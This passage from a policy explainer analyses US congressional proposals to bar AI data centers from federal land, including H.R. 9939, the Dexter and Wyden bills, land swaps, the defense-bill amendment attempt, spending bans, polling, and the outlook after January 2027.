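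Neither Oregon bill seems to require the removal of existing data centers. That makes little difference on BLM land for now, because the agency withdrew its only data center approval before construction began. A removal requirement would matter much more on military bases and Energy Department sites, which these bills don't cover.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met several requirements. The laws would have to make the federal government review and approve AI products before their release, and ensure that the economic gains from AI reached workers as well as the owners of technology companies. They would also have to prevent new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let affected communities reject them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.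 Congress has struggled to pass even modest data center bills, so the moratorium could easily last for many years.

Sanders's bill also addresses the objection that companies would simply build abroad. The text published by the U.S. Senate would stop exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean nearly every country. Such a rule is less necessary in Tlaib's bill, which would still let companies build on private land in the United States.

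### Land the government sells or swaps

The ban in H.R. 9939 would normally stop applying to a site once the government sold it, and the bill doesn't seem to address such sales. The June amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has no clause on sales or transfers, and the Office of Rep. Rashida Tlaib mentions none in its summary of the bill. The ban could even encourage sales, because an agency that could no longer lease a site to a data center company might sell it instead, where the land laws allowed.

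Highland Digital wants to build data centers on 36 acres of Prince William Forest Park in Virginia and has proposed trading wetlands for the land. Such a swap could get around the ban. H.R. 9939 would forbid the data centers as long as the 36 acres belonged to the park, but after the swap the land would be private and the company could build. The ban would then apply to the wetlands the government had acquired, where nobody was planning a data center. The company might still have trouble if its power line had to cross remaining parkland, because the bill also bans associated infrastructure.

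Dexter's bill wouldn't forbid the swap, but it would probably make the land useless to Highland Digital. The deed to the 36 acres would have to state that the land returns to public ownership if anyone uses it for a data center, unless an act of Congress specifically authorizes that use. The company would risk losing the land, and presumably the buildings on it, when the data center opened. Banks would be unlikely to finance construction on those terms. BLM already puts similar clauses in deeds when it sells land at low prices to local governments for parks and schools.

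But the clause would work badly with Dexter's wide definition. Suppose a hospital buys former BLM land near Las Vegas and puts a server room in the basement. The 2007 definition can cover a room in a larger building, so the hospital's lender might worry that the land could revert. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, but lenders and title insurers dislike relying on a court to do so.

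Wyden's bill, as his office describes it, is more direct and would ban the sale or transfer of public lands for building new data centers. That would block the Virginia swap at the start, since the company has said it wants the land for that purpose.

A test based on purpose is easier to evade than a deed restriction. If BLM sold 500 acres to a warehouse company in 2028 and the company resold the land to a data center developer in 2031, the original sale would be legal under Wyden's bill as long as the buyer had intended to build warehouses. Dexter's restriction would still be in the deed, and the land would revert once the developer used it for a data center. But her approach depends on an official noticing the breach, perhaps decades after the sale, and being willing to enforce the deed.

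The two bills may be more alike than this comparison suggests. DataCenterFeed notes that Dexter's press release describes a ban on the "development, sale or transfer" of land for data centers, although her text allows sales and relies on the deed to enforce the ban. Wyden's office uses the same phrase, so his text could work the same way.

Neither Oregon bill would restrict sales of Energy Department or military land. H.R. 9939 covers that land but apparently not its sale. Even if Congress passed all three bills, the Energy Department could perhaps sell the Paducah site to Brookfield instead of leasing it, because existing law lets the department transfer land at some former nuclear sites for economic development. Tlaib could restrict such sales by adding Dexter's deed clause to her bill while keeping her definitions of federal land and AI data centers.

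Congress can also order land sales itself. In 2025 the Senate considered selling up to 3 million acres of public lands to offset other spending, according to *Public Lands Integrity Act* (2026), from Senator Michael Bennet's office. That is about 125 times the area of the data center applications on BLM land. Senators dropped the plan after strong opposition from both parties. Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, has since proposed safeguards against using reconciliation bills for such sales, with fellow Democrats Wyden, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico.

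Most of those 3 million acres would never have attracted a data center company. Still, one budget law could remove far more land from H.R. 9939's coverage than swaps like the one in Virginia could.

### The attempt to amend the defense bill

Tlaib first tried to attach her ban to H.R. 8800, the annual defense policy bill that Rep. John Garamendi also wanted to amend. Congress passes a defense policy bill nearly every year, and a ban included in it would not need to pass on its own.

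Tlaib's proposal looked unlikely to succeed from the start. On June 4, the House Armed Services Committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centers while preparing the bill, Picon and Davidson (2026) reported in *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*. Her text dates from June 15, three days before the deadline for members to submit amendments for debate by the full House.

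The Rules Committee decides which of those amendments can get a vote. On June 29, it approved terms for the debate by 8 votes to 4, but the House rejected them the next day, 198–224. The committee tried again on July 20, and the House approved the terms the following day, 214–211, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). Both times, the committee's terms allowed only the amendments on its list.

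Members submitted more than 650 amendments. The committee allowed more than 300 of them, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. Tlaib's was probably not among them. The committee didn't even allow a much milder proposal from Rep. Hillary Scholten, another Michigan Democrat, that would have made the Pentagon's data centers use more efficient cooling. Tlaib also introduced H.R. 9939 two days after the House agreed to the terms, which suggests that she had given up on the defense bill. The House later passed the defense bill, according to the Office of Speaker Johnson's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act*.

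If Tlaib's amendment had been on the list, it would have received a vote but probably would not have become law, because Republicans controlled the House, and the Senate and the President would also have had to accept it. For her supporters, the main benefit would have been a public record of each member's position.

### The House bills in committee

The House referred H.R. 9939 only to the Natural Resources Committee, although the bill also covers military bases and Energy Department laboratories. The single referral helps the bill slightly, since fewer chairs can hold it up. But the committee's chair in this Congress is a Republican, who has little reason to schedule a vote on a bill that conflicts with the President's policy. The committee doesn't seem to have acted on it.

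The House's entry for H.R. 9939 lists only the five original cosponsors. Dexter's narrower bill started with 13, whom the trade press describes as Democrats. Her bill may be easier to support because it would not close a laboratory's supercomputer or a data center on an Army base. Still, Dexter and her cosponsors were only about 7 percent of House Democrats. The House sent her bill to the Natural Resources Committee and, because it covers national forests, to the Agriculture Committee.

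Dexter says the government could hand over "millions of acres" of BLM land for data centers. Known applications from companies cover about 24,000 acres, so the total could reach millions only under a much larger program.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9442*, the House version of the moratorium went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and to the Foreign Affairs Committee, the latter presumably because of the bill's export controls. The Senate version is with the Commerce Committee. Tlaib and at least three of her cosponsors, McGovern, Grijalva and Watson Coleman, also back the House moratorium. They evidently see the federal land ban as a step toward a wider halt, or as something that might pass sooner.

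A House majority can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. Tlaib started with six signatures, including her own, and few weeks remain before the bill lapses.

### Wyden's bill in the Senate

Wyden introduced his bill after press reports about the applications for BLM land, including one for a site near Hermiston in eastern Oregon. He called it an "ironclad path" to keeping data centers off public lands under any administration, though a later Congress could repeal it.

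Senate Republicans blocked Wyden's bill almost immediately. By October 1, his office had published a release headed "Senate Republicans Block Wyden Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands", which is linked from its announcement of the bill. The headline therefore refers to events around September 30, not to the better-known dispute in November.

Wyden had probably asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, since a new bill can hardly reach the floor so quickly any other way. Under this procedure, a senator asks the chamber to approve a bill at once, and a single objection blocks the request. The objection brought Wyden press coverage, and the bill could still go through the ordinary committee process.

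Democrats had also blocked a Republican-backed bill that month, a House-passed measure meant to protect Americans from the energy costs of data centers. Heinrich blocked it on September 17, arguing that it didn't go far enough, and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Later that month, Senate Democrats gave the same reason for blocking a Republican effort to pass such a bill, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. By October, each party had blocked the other's preferred response to data centers, and households had no new federal protection.

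### The November dispute over the permitting bill

In November, Wyden tried again by offering his ban as an amendment to the permitting bill (S. 5653), which aims to speed up approval of energy projects and other infrastructure. Some of the bill's backers presented it as a way to keep the data center boom going. Sen. Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma, a Republican and former pipeline executive, told the Senate on November 17 that data centers showed why new infrastructure was needed to keep energy affordable. He warned that the country would lose its lead in data centers and AI if the bill failed.

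The Senate usually votes on amendments under a time agreement that lists the ones that will get a vote and sets how long senators can debate them. Every senator has to consent to the agreement. On the evening of November 18, the senators managing the bill proposed a list that left out Wyden's amendment. Wyden and Merkley objected, which also held up the votes on everyone else's amendments, according to Groetzinger.

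Wyden accused Republicans of blocking "a simple vote" because they were afraid to stand up to Trump. Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026) described the dispute in similar terms on November 19. Republicans wouldn't schedule his vote, but Wyden also wouldn't let the other votes go ahead without it. The permitting bill is bipartisan, so some of its Democratic backers may not have wanted an amendment that could break up the deal.

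Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the deal would "fall apart" if the Senate removed provisions that Sen. Mike Lee of Utah had sought. Those provisions, which tribal nations oppose, would limit reviews of projects under the National Historic Preservation Act. A ban on data centers on public lands would be at least as hard for Republicans to accept as losing those provisions.

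Groetzinger presents Armstrong's and Guthrie's remarks as an admission that the permitting bill would speed up data centers on public lands, though both were talking about data centers and energy in general. The inference is still reasonable, since a data center on BLM land needs power lines and power plants as much as one anywhere else. Armstrong also told colleagues that the bill would make data centers pay "100 percent" of the cost of upgrading the grid for them, which would address one of Tlaib's complaints if the final text required it.

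As of November 19, the Senate had not agreed on a schedule or voted on Wyden's amendment. The bill's managers could allow a vote on it, persuade him to withdraw his objection, or try to end debate without his consent, which takes 60 votes and several days. He might well lose a vote, but it would require senators from western states to say publicly whether they wanted data centers on public lands, which may be much of what he wants.

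If the Senate adopted the amendment, Wyden's ban would have its best chance of becoming law in the current Congress, because the President might not want to veto a permitting bill he otherwise liked.

### A spending ban and a bill to regulate

Congress could also stop agencies from spending money on data center projects. On October 7, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER, 2026) asked the leaders of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees to add such a provision to the next government funding bill. The provision would bar the Interior Department, the Forest Service and other agencies from using appropriated money to "sell, transfer, lease, or otherwise make" public lands available for private hyperscale data centers and their infrastructure.

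The proposal covers sales, which H.R. 9939 apparently doesn't, and would not affect government supercomputers. It would prevent staff from processing applications. For example, a BLM employee couldn't spend paid hours preparing a right-of-way for a data center, so the application would stall. The ban wouldn't undo a lease that an agency had already signed.

People would argue over what "hyperscale" means. Analysts commonly use it for data centers of more than about 100 MW. Under that definition, the ban would cover the 167 MW Townsite data center but not a 90 MW one. "Public lands" would also need a definition, since the letter mentions other federal agencies but not military bases.

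A spending ban normally lasts only as long as the funding bill, so Congress would have to renew it every year. Such bans can still last for decades. Congress has renewed the Hyde Amendment, which restricts federal funding for abortion, since 1976. The advantage of a spending ban is that Congress has to pass funding bills to keep the government open, so a President who vetoed one over data centers would risk a shutdown.

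Sen. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat from Nevada, where Townsite is located, is taking a more cautious approach. Her office told Olalde in November that she was working on a bill to "regulate" data centers on public lands. She sits on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee and plans to use its oversight powers to address the lack of openness about the projects.

A law regulating data centers on public lands might help developers in one way. BLM has never formally determined that data centers are a lawful use of its land, and opponents argue that they aren't. If Congress set rules for approving them, it would probably settle that question in the developers' favor. Cortez Masto could avoid this by stating that her bill doesn't authorize any data center, but then BLM would still have to defend each approval under existing land law.

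### Divisions in both parties

Democrats agree much more about the harms of data centers than about stopping them. Sen. John Fetterman opposes a nationwide moratorium. Rep. Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on energy, doesn't support one either, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. She said she understood the position of Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, who had told her that local governments in his district kept sending him resolutions against AI data centers. But she didn't think Congress could "just stop everything now".

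A ban limited to public lands avoids much of this disagreement because it leaves most of the country open for construction. Castor's objection wouldn't apply to Dexter's bill and would apply only partly to H.R. 9939, which would stop the Energy Department's three large campuses but no private projects on private land.

Some supporters have moved toward tougher measures during the year. In March, Watson Coleman introduced a bill to have the Energy Department study how data centers affect health, the environment and the economy, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. By July she was backing both the moratorium and Tlaib's ban.

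Republicans generally want more data centers, but many also want to protect voters from the costs. Guthrie's office called a moratorium "not the answer" and warned that it could slow American innovation as the country competes with China. The bill that Castor cosponsored with Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, would instead have states consider making large electricity users pay the full cost of serving them.

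Other Republicans have their own proposals:

- **Separate power.** Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want data centers to find power sources independent of the grid, according to E&E News' *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*.
- **A pledge in law.** Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed writing a White House pledge to protect electricity customers into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*.
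- **Local control.** Rep. Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced H.R. 10119 on August 20, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10119 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026), to stop the federal government from overriding state and local zoning for data centers.

Barrett's bill shows that some Republicans partly agree with opponents of data centers. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) protects local authority only on "non-Federal land", so it would not help Boulder City, which complains that it had no say over federal land inside its limits. If Barrett removed that restriction, his bill would let towns refuse a data center on BLM land without banning it everywhere, and a few Republicans might find that easier to support than Tlaib's bill.

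### What the polls show

Polls are unfavorable to the data center industry. In a Financial Times survey published on June 4, 26 percent of Americans supported building more data centers, a smaller share than in other major countries such as Germany and Britain, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Gallup found in May that about 70 percent opposed a data center in their own area, and in the August poll far more people thought new data centers were bad for the country than good.

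Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers, the first of its kind in the country. More than 350,000 people signed a petition against a data center beside the zoo in Nashville.

These numbers don't necessarily mean that people support H.R. 9939. Someone who opposes a data center nearby might prefer that the company build in a remote desert or at an old uranium plant. Pollsters would learn more by asking separately about national forests, BLM land, military bases and contaminated sites, and by mentioning that some projects might move to private land. Tlaib's ban would probably get more support for national forests than for the old uranium plant in Paducah.

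Wyden said after the November midterms that Americans had "overwhelmingly voted to rein in data centers". That may be true where data centers were on the ballot. But in congressional elections people vote on prices, the war, the President and much else, so the results are weak evidence of their views on one land-use policy.

### What changes in January 2027

A Congress lasts two years, and the current one ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, even if one chamber has passed it. The permitting bill faces the same deadline as the bans. Sponsors routinely reintroduce the same idea several times. If Tlaib's ban lapses, she would have to reintroduce it under a new number and ask her colleagues to sign on again. She could also add a rule on land sales to the new version.

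Democrats won the midterms, which matters most in the House, where the majority party chairs every committee and can pass a bill without the other party's votes. Huffman, the top Democrat on the Natural Resources Committee, would probably become its chair. In September, he joined Titus in questioning the Interior Department about data centers on public lands. McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee and a cosponsor of H.R. 9939, would probably chair that committee. He could give Tlaib the vote on next year's defense bill that she seems not to have gotten in 2026.

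A committee majority can also issue subpoenas. Burgum could leave Huffman's questions unanswered when they came only in a letter from the minority, but a subpoena for BLM's applications or the leases at Paducah and Portsmouth would be much harder to ignore. It could also fill gaps in the public record, such as the rent and how long each company may stay, without a new law.

Passing a ban would remain very difficult. Democrats will be well short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, so they would need Republican votes. Trump is President until January 2029 and would surely veto a bill that ended his program. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

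A spending ban is therefore probably the most realistic option before 2029. It would need the same Senate votes and the President's signature, but Democrats could trade it for something Republicans wanted in the same funding bill. The most likely version would cover BLM land and national forests but not military bases, since few members of either party want to be accused of denying the Pentagon computing power.
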